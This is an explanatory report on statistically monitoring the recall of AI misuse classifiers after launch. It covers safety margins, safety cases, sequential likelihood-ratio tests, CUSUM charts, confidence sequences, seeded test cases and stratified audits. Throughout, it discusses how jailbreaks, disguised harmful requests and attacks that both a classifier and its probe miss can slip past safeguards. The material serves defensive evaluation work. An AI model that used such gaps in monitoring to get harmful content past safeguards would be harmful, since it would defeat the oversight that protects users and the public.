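In an inconclusive week, the team has options besides doing nothing or replacing the classifier. It can look for more positives, the only response that directly reduces the uncertainty. It can also make the existing classifier stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks a message.

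Lowering version B's score threshold cannot reduce recall on the same requests, because every message that B blocked before still scores above the new threshold. It won't help with harmful messages that score near zero. A rollback doesn't guarantee that recall will hold, because version A might be worse than version B.

The drawback of the lower threshold is more false positives. In the invented week with two million messages, version B blocked 381 benign ones. If that number doubled to 762, the false positive rate would still be under 0.04%.

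Anthropic calls this kind of adjustment a "safety margin." The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In cybersecurity, the margin covers many tasks that Anthropic calls low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems, and the company says it still blocks a large fraction of them.

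After the Amazon report, Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user still gets an answer, so each false positive does less harm and a wider margin is easier to accept.

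Human review is another intermediate step. The system can hold requests that score just below the threshold until a person has checked them. This delays some users and needs staff, but each check adds a label from the part of the traffic where misses are likely.

The team could link these responses to the weekly count. The table shows one possible scheme and the share of weeks in which each response would apply.

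| Caught out of 20 | Response | If true recall is 95% | If true recall is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 or 20 | Routine labelling | 74% | 18% |
| 17 or 18 | Search for more positives | 25% | 47% |
| 16 | Lower the score threshold and review borderline requests | 1.3% | 18% |
| 15 or fewer | Roll back | 0.3% | 17% |

A healthy classifier would trigger extra labelling in about one week in four and a more disruptive response in about one week in 60. A classifier at 85% recall would trigger some response in 82% of weeks, although the data would seldom prove that anything was wrong. The original rule rolls back a healthy classifier in 7.5% of weeks, and this scheme replaces most of those rollbacks with a request for more labels.

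A count gives every miss the same weight, however, and a single miss can be serious enough to require action. Anthropic's draft framework for jailbreaks in cybersecurity rates each one from 0 to 4, based on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A team should have a similar exception, so that a week with 19 catches and one miss does not count as good if the miss was a jailbreak that works on everything.

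### Safety cases and evidence after launch

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It belongs with the clearance rules because the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out such an argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. Its threshold applies to expected harm, not recall. A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. A model then uses these times to estimate how much harm the assistant would add, given how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt.

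Pre-launch evidence is not sufficient for this argument, since many more people will search for jailbreaks after launch and may share what they find. The developer therefore follows three policies:

- It deploys the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
- It keeps the red team working throughout deployment, with access to jailbreaks that circulate on the internet or on black markets.
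- If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, it corrects the deployment within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

The month is arbitrary, but Clymer and colleagues show how to test whether it is short enough. They simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, risk crosses the threshold three months later, because people who want to cause harm need time to use what they learn. A one-month response would therefore be fast enough. It would be too slow if an attacker could do large-scale harm within days, a case they leave to future work.

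A recall monitor with 20 positives a week would fit badly into this schedule. In four weeks the team would collect 80 positives, and version B could miss at most three of them to clear a 90% floor. With a true recall of 95%, it would do that only 43% of the time. The hypothetical developer also retrains its classifiers every 24 hours to close newly found holes, so nine weeks of recall data would combine about 60 versions.

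The red team largely avoids this problem because it makes its own attacks and doesn't wait for reviewers to find harmful requests in live traffic. But its results have other weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and much of the evidence in the safety case is expert judgement. They also warn that very conservative evaluations could be "crying wolf" and burden developers needlessly, which is the usual objection to clearance rules.

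AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers plan regular reassessments and consider that plan, along with the existing evidence, when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. By this standard, 95% recall in pre-launch tests would not be enough to approve version B without a credible way to notice a later decline. The weekly rule is meant to provide one, but it has a 40% chance of passing a classifier with 85% recall, and the launch decision should take that into account.

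The example safety case also claims that the safeguards will stay in place for the whole deployment. The evidence for this claim is the developer's own policies and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. But a software flag that Anthropic itself had created caused the 11-month gap in its biological classifiers. The evidence should therefore also include a regular check that the classifier is scoring the traffic.

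## How can evidence be combined across weeks?

At 20 confirmed positives a week, the team has more than 1,000 after a year, yet its rule uses only 20 at a time. Combining weeks gives much stronger evidence. However, old results can hide a recent decline, and the more often the team rechecks the growing record, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. Sequential tests, which are designed for data that arrive gradually, account for the repeated checks. A variant called CUSUM also largely prevents old results from hiding a decline, but its guarantee against false alarms is weaker.

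### A rolling window

Suppose the team computes recall over the last four weeks, using 80 positives. If version B caught 76 of them, the exact 95% interval is 87.7% to 98.6%, much narrower than the 75.1% to 99.9% for 19 out of 20. An alarm rule with 95% confidence would fire at 14 or more misses. If true recall had been 80% for all four weeks, the rule would fire 75% of the time, compared with 37% for the same kind of rule applied to one week.

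Just after a decline, however, most of the data in the window predates it. If recall falls from 95% to 80%, the expected number of misses in the window rises from 4 to 7 after one week, then to 10, 13 and 16 over the next three. The alarm will usually come in the third or fourth week. If recall collapses to 50%, the window rule fires in the first week only 42% of the time, while the single-week rule with a cut-off of 16 fires 99.4% of the time. A team that adopts a window should therefore keep a single-week rule to catch collapses.

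### Why repeated checks need a different test

If the team kept all its data instead of dropping old weeks, and recomputed an ordinary confidence interval every Monday, the chance of a false positive would rise with each test, because the usual 5% error rate applies to a single analysis at a sample size fixed in advance. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this increase in 1969. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter on the design of studies with repeated tests, gives their results. With equally spaced tests at a nominal 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 14.2% after five tests, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000.

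Five tests on fresh, independent samples would have a 22.6% chance of a false positive. The chance is lower for a growing dataset because each look reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. It still rises with each look, and a false positive becomes certain if the number of looks is unlimited. The problem also affects yes-or-no outcomes like catches and misses. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (R-bloggers, 2014) describes 10,000 simulations of this binomial case, and nearly all the results match the first significant figure of the 1969 calculations.

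Researchers running clinical trials deal with this by planning their looks at the data. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. He also stressed that researchers should specify the number and timing of the looks beforehand. A team monitoring a classifier can't do that because it doesn't know how long the classifier will be in use.

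It could instead divide the 5% among an endless series of looks, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tried this on simulated data and found that the interval did not shrink as data accumulated, because so little of the error allowance was left for each new look. Dividing the allowance more slowly helped, but the interval was still wider than one from a test designed for continuous checking.

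### A running likelihood ratio

One such test is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. It compares two hypotheses, that true recall is 90% and that it is 80%. A miss has a probability of 10% if recall is 90% and 20% if recall is 80%, so it is twice as likely under the second hypothesis. A catch is 0.8/0.9 = 8/9 times as likely. The team starts with a ratio of 1 and never resets it, multiplying it by 2 for each miss and by 8/9 for each catch. If the ratio ever reaches 20, the team raises an alarm.

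The table gives the effect of one week on the ratio.

| Caught out of 20 | The week multiplies the ratio by |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 19 | 0.21 |
| 18 | 0.48 |
| 17 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 2.43 |
| 15 | 5.47 |
| 14 | 12.3 |
| 13 | 27.7 |

If version B catches 16 out of 20 every week from launch, the ratio is 2.4 after one week, 5.9 after two, 14.4 after three and 34.9 after four, so the alarm goes off in week four. None of these weeks would trigger a 95% alarm rule by itself. A single week with 13 or fewer catches can set off the alarm without any evidence from earlier weeks.

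The likelihood ratio can also be read as a bet. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a software package for evaluating AI systems, describes a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. If the claim is true, the gambler can get rich only by luck, so a large fortune is evidence that the claim is false. Here the gambler's money doubles with each miss and shrinks by a ninth with each catch.

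### Why the false-alarm rate stays below 5%

If true recall is p, the next request multiplies the ratio by 2 with probability 1 − p and by 8/9 with probability p. The average multiplier is

2(1 − p) + (8/9)p = 2 − (10/9)p

This equals 1 when recall is 90% and is less than 1 when recall is higher, so the expected ratio never grows as long as version B is at or above the floor.

Now choose any number of requests, n, and freeze the ratio as soon as it reaches 20. The frozen ratio still starts at 1 and has no expected growth, so its average after n requests is at most 1. It is at least 20 whenever the alarm has gone off and is never negative, which means that

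20 × P(alarm within n requests) ≤ 1

The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%. Since this holds for every n, the bound covers the whole life of the classifier, however often the team checks. This result is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. By contrast, the original weekly rule has a 7.5% chance of a false rollback in a single week at 95% recall.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, tracks the same ratio but has two thresholds. To limit false alarms to about 5% and missed declines to about 10%, it rejects version B when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. A perfect first week brings the ratio down to 0.095, so Wald's test would accept version B and stop. Stopping makes sense for a batch of factory parts, which doesn't change after inspection. A classifier's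 recall can fall after a good week, so the monitoring version removes the lower threshold.

The proof requires that the next positive has at most a 10% chance of being a miss, whatever has happened so far. Requests don't have to be independent, but harmful campaigns still break this condition because one miss makes another in the same campaign more likely.

The team can avoid this by placing one bet per campaign. If s is the share of a campaign's requests that version B missed, the multiplier becomes 1 + (10/9)(s − 0.1), which is again 2 for a complete miss and 8/9 for a complete catch. Suppose four campaigns of five requests each arrive in a week, and version B misses every request in one campaign and catches all the others. Betting on each request would multiply the ratio by 5.5, compared with 1.4 for one bet per campaign. The second figure measures the evidence more fairly, at least when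 campaigns are similar in size.

### Slow declines and long good records

The test is tuned to a recall of 80%, so it is slow to detect smaller declines. With 17 catches out of 20 every week, the ratio grows by only 8% a week. To estimate the average wait, we take the average growth of the ratio's logarithm per request, which at a true recall of r is

(1 − r) × ln 2 + r × ln(8/9)

and divide it into ln 20, or 3.0. At 85% recall the growth is 0.0039 per request, so the alarm takes about 777 requests, or 39 weeks. A test tuned to 85% multiplies the ratio by 1.5 for a miss and by 17/18 for a catch, and needs about 12 weeks.

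| True recall from launch | Average wait, tuned to 80% | Average wait, tuned to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 39 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 80% | 3.4 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| 50% | 0.5 weeks | 0.9 weeks |

(Actual waits are slightly longer, because the final miss usually carries the ratio past 20.)

A team that doesn't know how large a decline to expect can run both tests and raise an alarm when the average of the two ratios reaches 20. An average of two fair bets is still a fair bet, so Ville's inequality applies to it. In the worst case, one ratio has to reach 40 by itself, which takes about 15 weeks at 85% recall and just over four weeks at 80%. GLIDE averages over a continuous range of bets instead of two.

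A decline to 88%, two points below the floor, is hard to detect whichever bet the team chooses. The ratios for both tests in the table tend to shrink at that recall, so the tests may never raise an alarm. At 20 positives a week, even a test designed for 88% would take about 71 weeks on average, so the team can't expect to notice the decline within a year.

A different problem is that a long good record delays the alarm. Suppose version B catches 19 out of 20 every week for 30 weeks. Each week multiplies the ratio by 0.21, so it ends up below 10⁻²⁰. If version B then starts catching only 16 out of 20, the ratio has to climb back from there, and the alarm comes after 56 weeks instead of four. The team wants to know whether recall is low now, but the test compares 90% recall with 80% recall *since launch*, and the 30 good weeks are overwhelming evidence against the second.

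### CUSUM

The usual remedy is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. It uses the same ratio but resets it to 1 whenever a week ends with it below 1. Without the reset, a run of good weeks could push the ratio so low that later bad weeks would take longer to bring it back up.

Logarithms turn this into a rule that the team can work out by hand. A week with m misses out of 20 adds

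m × ln 2 − (20 − m) × ln(9/8) = 0.811 × (m − 2.9)

to the logarithm of the ratio. We can drop the constant factor of 0.811 and round 2.9 up to 3. The team then keeps a score S, which starts at zero, and updates it once a week:

S = max(0, previous S + misses − 3)

It rolls version B back when S reaches a threshold, such as 3. If the weekly misses are 1, 4, 3 and 5, S is 0, 1, 1 and then 3, which triggers a rollback in the fourth week. Three misses out of 20 is 85% recall, halfway between the two hypotheses, so S rises in weeks that look more like 80% recall than 90%.

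The next table compares the CUSUM with two of the earlier rules. The figures are exact averages for 20 positives a week, with S starting at zero.

| Rule: roll back after | Weeks to a false rollback (95%) | Weeks to a rollback at 85% | At 80% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week under 16 caught | 389 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| CUSUM reaches 2 | 362 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Three weeks in a row under 18 caught | 2,514 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
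| CUSUM reaches 3 | 2,491 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 3, the CUSUM causes false rollbacks about as rarely as the rule that requires three bad weeks in a row, but it is faster at every level of degradation and reacts to a collapse in its first week. With a threshold of 2, it improves slightly on the best single-week rule. These gains are modest because 20 positives a week provide little evidence for any rule to use.

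The CUSUM's advantage over the never-reset test is larger after a long good record. While true recall is 95%, the score S is zero in about 98% of weeks. If S is zero when version B starts catching 16 out of 20 every week, it rises by one a week and reaches 3 in the third week, whether the good record lasted 30 weeks or 300.

The score also works when the number of confirmed positives varies from week to week. Instead of subtracting 3, the team subtracts 15% of the number of positives it confirmed that week. If version B misses one of nine positives, the score falls slightly, whereas the original rule would have triggered a rollback. A week with no positives leaves the score unchanged.

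Hospitals use CUSUM charts to watch for a rise in deaths after surgery, where failures are also rare and arrive one at a time.

Because of the reset, a CUSUM has no lifetime guarantee against false alarms. It will eventually raise one if it runs long enough, so its guarantee concerns the average time until that happens. Podkopaev and Ramdas link this to the previous test by describing a procedure that starts a new sequential test every week and raises an alarm as soon as any of them does. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that if each test has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most δ, the procedure's average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ.

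If the CUSUM raises an alarm when its ratio reaches A, false alarms will be at least A weeks apart on average. To see why, suppose a new gambler arrives each week with one unit and bets on that week and all later ones. The CUSUM ratio is the fortune of the richest gambler. If true recall is at or above the floor, the gamblers' expected total is at most what they brought, which is one unit per week. An alarm means that one of them holds at least A, so on average at least A weeks must have passed. A threshold of 20 therefore guarantees an average of at least 20 weeks between false alarms, and a threshold of 104 guarantees two years. With 16 catches a week, raising the threshold from 20 to 104 delays the alarm from the fourth week to the sixth.

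This bound covers the worst case, a true recall of exactly 90%, and is conservative even then. For the hand-calculated rule with a threshold of 3, it guarantees an average of at least 14 weeks, while the exact average is 49. At the validated recall of 95%, the average is 2,491 weeks, or about 48 years.

Late labels can distort a CUSUM. If an investigator confirms six misses in one week from requests made over the past six weeks, counting them all in that week raises the score by three and triggers a rollback. The score might never have risen above zero if each miss had been counted in the week of its request. Counting by request date solves this too, as long as the team recomputes the score from that date onward.

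### Confidence sequences

The team can use a running ratio to decide whether to raise an alarm, but people who read a dashboard usually want a range for recall. They can get one from a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals updated as data arrive. With a stated probability, such as 95%, every interval in the series contains true recall, so readers can check it as often as they like. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability only at a single time chosen in advance.

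To build one, the team runs a separate bet against every possible value of recall and keeps the values whose bets have never reached 20. If each bet averages over all alternative recalls with equal weight, the calculation reduces to a simple condition. After c catches out of n positives, a recall of p stays in the interval if

C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c) > 0.05/(n + 1)

The left-hand side is the binomial probability of exactly c catches. The next table compares this interval with the ordinary one for an observed recall of 95%.

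| Data | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks (76 of 80) | 87.7% to 98.6% | 82.4% to 99.5% |
| 52 weeks (988 of 1,040) | 93.5% to 96.2% | 92.0% to 97.1% |

The confidence sequence is wider than the ordinary interval because it must stay valid when checked every week. It is more than 50% wider after four weeks and nearly twice as wide after a year.

The team can use the same sequence for both the alarm rule and the clearance rule, comparing it with the floor as it would an ordinary interval. If the team only wants clearance, it can use a more focused test of the hypothesis that recall is 90% or lower against a recall of 95%. Each catch then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 19/18, and each miss halves it. The team can clear version B when the ratio reaches 20.

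With 19 catches a week, this happens in week nine. The fixed plan with 180 positives also took nine weeks, but the team had to choose that plan in advance and wait until the end. With the running ratio, the team can stop whenever the evidence is sufficient, or continue after an unlucky start without raising the error rate. Because of this flexibility, a flawless classifier needs 56 catches in a row, compared with 29 in the shortest fixed plan.

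Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* that a conclusion of "safe" carries over to the future only if the distribution of the data stays the same. An alarm does not have this limit. If attackers change their methods in week ten, we can't use a clearance from week nine to predict how version B will do against the new methods.

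### Comparing live recall with the launch test

So far the floor has been a fixed 90%. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether a model's performance has fallen since launch by more than a set tolerance, allowing for error in the estimates of both launch and current performance. Their method works for any loss between 0 and 1. In the running example, a miss has a loss of 1 and a catch a loss of 0, so the *risk*, or expected loss, is the miss rate. The procedure has four steps.

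1. From the launch test, compute an upper confidence bound on the risk. If version B caught 190 of 200 test positives, the miss rate was 5% and the 97.5% upper bound is 9.0%.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as five percentage points. The alarm line is then 9.0% + 5% = 14%.
3. After each new label or batch of labels, compute a lower bound on the *running risk*, the average miss rate since launch. This bound comes from a confidence sequence, so it holds at all times together with a probability of 97.5%.
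4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound is above the line.

A false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to be wrong, so the probability of ever raising one is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. For step 3, when the data may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence that Howard, Ramdas and colleagues published in 2021. It remains valid if the risk changes, because it covers the average of the risks so far and doesn't assume they are all equal.

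The team's line of 14% corresponds to a recall of 86%, four points below its floor, mostly because the launch test had only 200 positives. With 2,000 positives and the same 5% miss rate, the upper bound would be about 6% and the line about 11%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed line, which seems the better choice for a team with a firm 90% floor because a small launch test would then not make the monitor more lenient.

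Their experiments show why they track risk and ignore harmless changes in the data. They trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones in batches of 50. An alarm was set to go off if the error rate rose by more than ten percentage points. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. In a second experiment, with photographs, only the densest of three levels of fog reliably reduced performance by more than the allowed amount. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images would also have raised alarms for the harmless distortions.

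They also confirmed that an ordinary bound fails when someone keeps rechecking it. A standard lower bound with a nominal 10% false-alarm rate stayed within that rate when they checked it once. When they recomputed it as data arrived, its false-alarm rate soon went above 10%, while the rate for a bound based on betting stayed below 10%.

However, the monitor in the main simulation could use up to 2,000 labelled items from the shifted distribution, far more than the running example provides. A team with 20 confirmed positives a week would need almost two years to collect that many.

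### How a running average hides a late decline

Like the never-reset ratio, the running risk responds slowly to a drop that follows many good weeks. Suppose version B has a recall of 95% for 30 weeks and then drops to 80%. Its average recall since launch takes another 15 weeks to fall to the 90% floor, so a monitor would have to wait that long even if it measured recall exactly. The statistical margin adds to the delay.

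Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give an example with a language model that answers exam questions. From step 200 onwards they mixed in questions that the model couldn't answer. The risk passed the allowed level at step 280, but the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas raised its alarm at about step 530. With one labelled answer per step, that is a delay of 250 labels, or more than 12 weeks at the team's rate. (Their own method, which adds machine-generated labels to the human ones, raised the alarm at about step 500.)

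GLIDE's documentation suggests averaging over only the most recent batches. Timans and colleagues change the hypothesis instead. They test whether the risk is within the limit at *every* step, where Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether its average is. Their gambler's fortune is

M = product of [1 + λ × (loss − limit)]

where λ is the stake, which must be fixed before each outcome. With a limit of 10% and a constant stake of 10/9, this is exactly the earlier ratio, with a factor of 2 for a miss and 8/9 for a catch. Timans and colleagues adjust the stake as they go along. It grows with the gap between the recent miss rate and the limit, and it is zero when the miss rate is below the limit.

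A gambler who bets nothing while the classifier is performing well loses no money, so a good record no longer drives the ratio towards zero. A good record can still delay the alarm, because the gambler bets nothing until the estimated miss rate passes the limit. If the estimate uses all the data since launch, this takes about 15 weeks, as before, in the example with 30 good weeks. If it uses only the last four weeks, the expected miss rate in the window passes 10% in the second week after the drop.

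Timans and colleagues caution that a short window makes the monitor more sensitive to misleading runs of data and so raises the risk of false alarms. Ville's inequality still limits that risk if the team uses the window only to set the size of the next bet, but not if the monitor also deletes old bets from the total. A CUSUM has no lifetime guarantee for the same reason.

In the paper's tests, on tasks such as classifying land use in satellite images taken over several years, a plain running average with no statistical margin raised too many false alarms. Among the monitors with a guarantee, the paper's own had the shortest delays.

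### Tracking misses or tracking something easier

All the methods above require labels showing whether each positive was caught, and these are scarce. The classifier's scores are more plentiful, but monitoring their distribution can raise alarms when the misses haven't changed. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, tested this on a question-answering service that returns a set of candidate answers, where a miss is a set that leaves out the correct one. They changed the service's scores in three ways without changing which sets were misses. A monitor that tests for any change in the scores raised an alarm in 14%, 96% and 97% of runs. Their own monitor, which bets on misses, did so in 0.3% of runs for each of the three changes.

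With a total false-alarm allowance of 5%, the monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs where a separate audit had rated the change harmful, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change.

Dubey and Huo also compared the betting monitor with a CUSUM that was given the miss rate after the change. When misses rose only from 10% to 12.3%, the CUSUM detected the change in over 90% of runs, and the betting monitor in 60%. But they had set the CUSUM's threshold to keep false alarms near 5% over 5,000 questions. Over 20,000 questions with the same threshold, its false alarm rate rose to around 20%, while the betting monitor's stayed at 3.6%. A team that tunes a CUSUM on one year of simulated data shouldn't expect the same false alarm rate over four years.

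Their main result is that the bets can continue without a reset however many times the system is upgraded, as safety classifiers often are, provided the operator fixes each version's permitted miss rate before seeing the results. If the permitted miss rate comes from a fresh test of each version, all those tests must share one error allowance. With 100 tests that each had a 5% chance of error, at least one would almost certainly be wrong. A fixed 90% recall floor removes the need for these tests. The team's running ratio then tests the claim that *whichever version was in use* had a recall of at least 90%, and the team can retrain the classifier every day without restarting the ratio.

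The method allows labels to arrive late only if the delay is unrelated to whether the item was a miss. Safety classifiers usually violate this condition because misses take longer to confirm than catches. Misses that haven't been confirmed yet can only make the never-reset ratio too low, so they delay the alarm without causing false alarms.

Two other recent methods try to do without labels after launch. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to models that keep adjusting themselves to new data. It replaces the unknown loss with a stand-in, such as the model's uncertainty about its own answer. The guarantee depends on the stand-in separating errors from correct answers about as well on new data as it did before launch. This is a strong assumption for a safety classifier, because a new way of disguising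 harmful content may well produce misses that the classifier confidently scores as harmless.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, study safety classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard 3. They train a small additional model, called a probe, to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong from the classifier's internal activations. They then use a sequential test to detect a sustained rise in likely errors, with separate counts for messages the classifier passed and messages it blocked, because the block rate doesn't change when harmful messages slip through.

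The monitor was tested on ten categories of harm that the probe had not seen in training, each gradually added to the traffic. It detected all ten categories in every run, 100 out of 100. At the first alarm, the new category typically made up 11.5% of all traffic.

That share is far higher than in the running example, where one message in 100,000 is harmful. On a service with two million messages a week, 11.5% would be 230,000 messages from a single campaign. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor can detect a new kind of attack when it arrives in large volume, but does not show whether it would detect recall falling from 95% to 80% on 20 requests a week. Sandoval and Topcu also acknowledge that the monitor can miss a change that leaves its estimated error counts the same. This would happen with an attack that both the classifier and the probe miss, and the team would learn of it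 only by finding the missed messages some other way.

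## How can a fixed labelling budget tell more about recall?

Besides using better tests on the 20 positives it confirms each week, the team can choose more carefully what to label. It can send version B its own harmful test requests, direct reviewers to the messages most likely to be misses, or have a language model label everything and use a few human labels to correct it. Each method can give more information per human label than a random audit, but they all work much less well when the live misses look nothing like the team's test cases and get low scores from its models.

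### Seeded test cases

A *seeded test case* is a known positive that the operator inserts into the live system to see whether the classifier catches it. Because the team already knows the right answer, it can spot misses as easily as catches. Suppose version B catches 190 of 200 seeded requests. The exact one-sided 95% lower bound on recall is then 91.7%, which is above the 90% floor. In a week with 20 confirmed positives, the lower bound is only 86.1% even if the classifier catches all of them.

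Suppose the team drew 200 new seeded cases every week and kept its 90% cut-off. If true recall were 95%, it would get a false alarm in about 0.1% of weeks, compared with 7.5% now. If recall fell to 85%, it would notice in 97% of weeks instead of 60%.

These figures measure recall on the seeded mix, not on live traffic. The earlier classifier catches 98% of plainly worded requests and 70% of disguised ones. If a tenth of the seeded cases are disguised, its seeded recall stays at 95.2% even when attackers switch to disguises and recall on live traffic drops below the floor.

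The team can partly correct for this by measuring recall separately for each type. With 100 plain and 100 disguised cases, it might find recalls of 98% and 70%, which it could then weight by the live mix. But it has to estimate that mix from confirmed positives. If six of the week's 20 are disguised, the 95% interval for the disguised share is 12% to 54%, which puts overall recall between 83% and 95%, even ignoring any error in the two seeded recalls. This estimate of the disguised share is probably also too low, because disguised requests are harder to find.

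If a team reuses the same 200 cases every week and the classifier always gives the same text the same score, the result can change only when someone changes the system. A fixed set is therefore very good for detecting a wrong model file or a misplaced threshold, but it can't detect new attacks. The cases must stay out of the training data, or the classifier will learn to recognise them.

Seeded cases can also reveal coverage gaps if they take the same route as users' messages. If Anthropic had sent some through its human feedback platforms while the biological classifiers were off, none would have been blocked. A test that called the classifier directly would have missed the gap.

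### Fake bombs at the airport

Airports have long tested baggage screeners in this way. Threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags and records how many the screener detects. Many countries require it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must take remedial training and pass a test before they can resume work if their hit rate is too low.

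The hit rate is a good guide to how well screeners detect real threats only if the fakes look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The average hit rate at the airport was 88%. The screeners judged that 24% of the images had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images.

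When the system projected the fake threat onto loose items in a tray, 65% of the images had a problem, compared with 8% when it used a bag or suitcase. A seeded request could stand out in a similar way if it arrived as a single message from a new account, because real attackers build up to their request over a long conversation.

Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose, since about two-thirds of the images seemed realistic. But their study measured realism and did not compare hit rates with the detection of real threats, which would be hard to do because real threats are so rare. They also warn that screeners might learn to look for flaws in the images instead of weapons, which would raise the hit rate without making anyone safer. A classifier trained on the red team's style of writing could do the same.

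### Stratified audits

To measure recall on live traffic, the team still has to find misses among the messages version B let through. A *stratified audit* divides these messages into groups, or strata, by how suspicious they look, and samples the suspicious ones more heavily. Each miss then counts in proportion to the number of messages it represents. If group h contains N_h messages and reviewers read n_h of them and find m_h misses, then

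estimated misses = sum over groups of N_h × m_h / n_h

and estimated recall is catches / (catches + estimated misses).

The smaller service from before has 19 catches, 100,000 passed messages and enough staff to read 1,000 of them. Its team can split the passed messages into the 1,000 highest-scoring and the other 99,000, then read 500 from each group.

| Group | Messages | Read | Misses found | Weight of each miss | Estimated misses |
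|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All others | 99,000 | 500 | 0 | 198 | 0 |

Estimated recall is 19/23, or 83%. In the simple random audit, a single miss lowered it to 16%.

The stratified audit is weakest in the bottom row, where it found no misses. By the rule of three, the 99,000 low-scoring messages could still contain about 600 misses, so the audit cannot rule out a recall of 3%. If there were five misses, four with high scores and one with a low score, the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses would be 22 for the simple random audit and 14 for the stratified one. Even 14 is far too large for estimating a total of five. If all five misses had high scores, the stratified audit's standard deviation would be 2.2.

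The gain therefore depends on how well the scores identify the misses. Version B's own scores may not do this well, since it scored every miss too low to block. Scores from a different model may work better. Either way, the team has to keep sampling the low-scoring group, because leaving it out would amount to assuming that it contains no misses.

### How many blocked messages to read

The same method applies to the split between blocked and passed messages. Shang and colleagues, who monitor Yahoo's email classifiers, worked out how heavily to oversample the items a classifier labels positive. For precision, more is always better, because precision depends only on those items. For recall there is an optimum, since every label spent on a predicted positive is one fewer for finding misses. The optimal oversampling rate is

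s* = (1/k) × √(Ω₀/Ω₁)

Here k is the number of predicted positives divided by the number of predicted negatives. Ω₁ is the odds that a predicted positive is truly positive, and Ω₀ is the odds that a predicted negative is truly positive. In the paper's mock example, s* is 1.8, so predicted positives should be sampled at 1.8 times the rate of predicted negatives.

By their formulas, oversampling hardly improves the recall estimate in that example: moving from equal sampling rates to the optimal ones narrows the margin of error by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Using the classifier's exact output counts for all traffic helps more and needs no extra labelling. That alone reduces the margin for 5,000 labelled emails from 6.2 points to 4.8.

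For the running example's week, with 400 blocked messages and nearly two million passed ones, s* is about 16. Even with this oversampling, only about three labels in every 1,000 would go to blocked messages, because passed ones are so numerous. These figures are rough, because the formulas assume at least five or ten items in each cell of the table. A team that spends most of its reviewing time on blocked messages is mainly measuring precision.

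### Pinterest's daily samples

Pinterest runs a system of this kind at scale. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates prevalence, the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. Each day, it draws items with a probability proportional to

views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

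The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk scores affect selection. The small constant ε gives even an item with a risk score near zero some chance of selection. A language model labels the sampled items, and the estimator divides each item's contribution by its selection probability p:

prevalence = Σ(views × label / p) / Σ(views / p)

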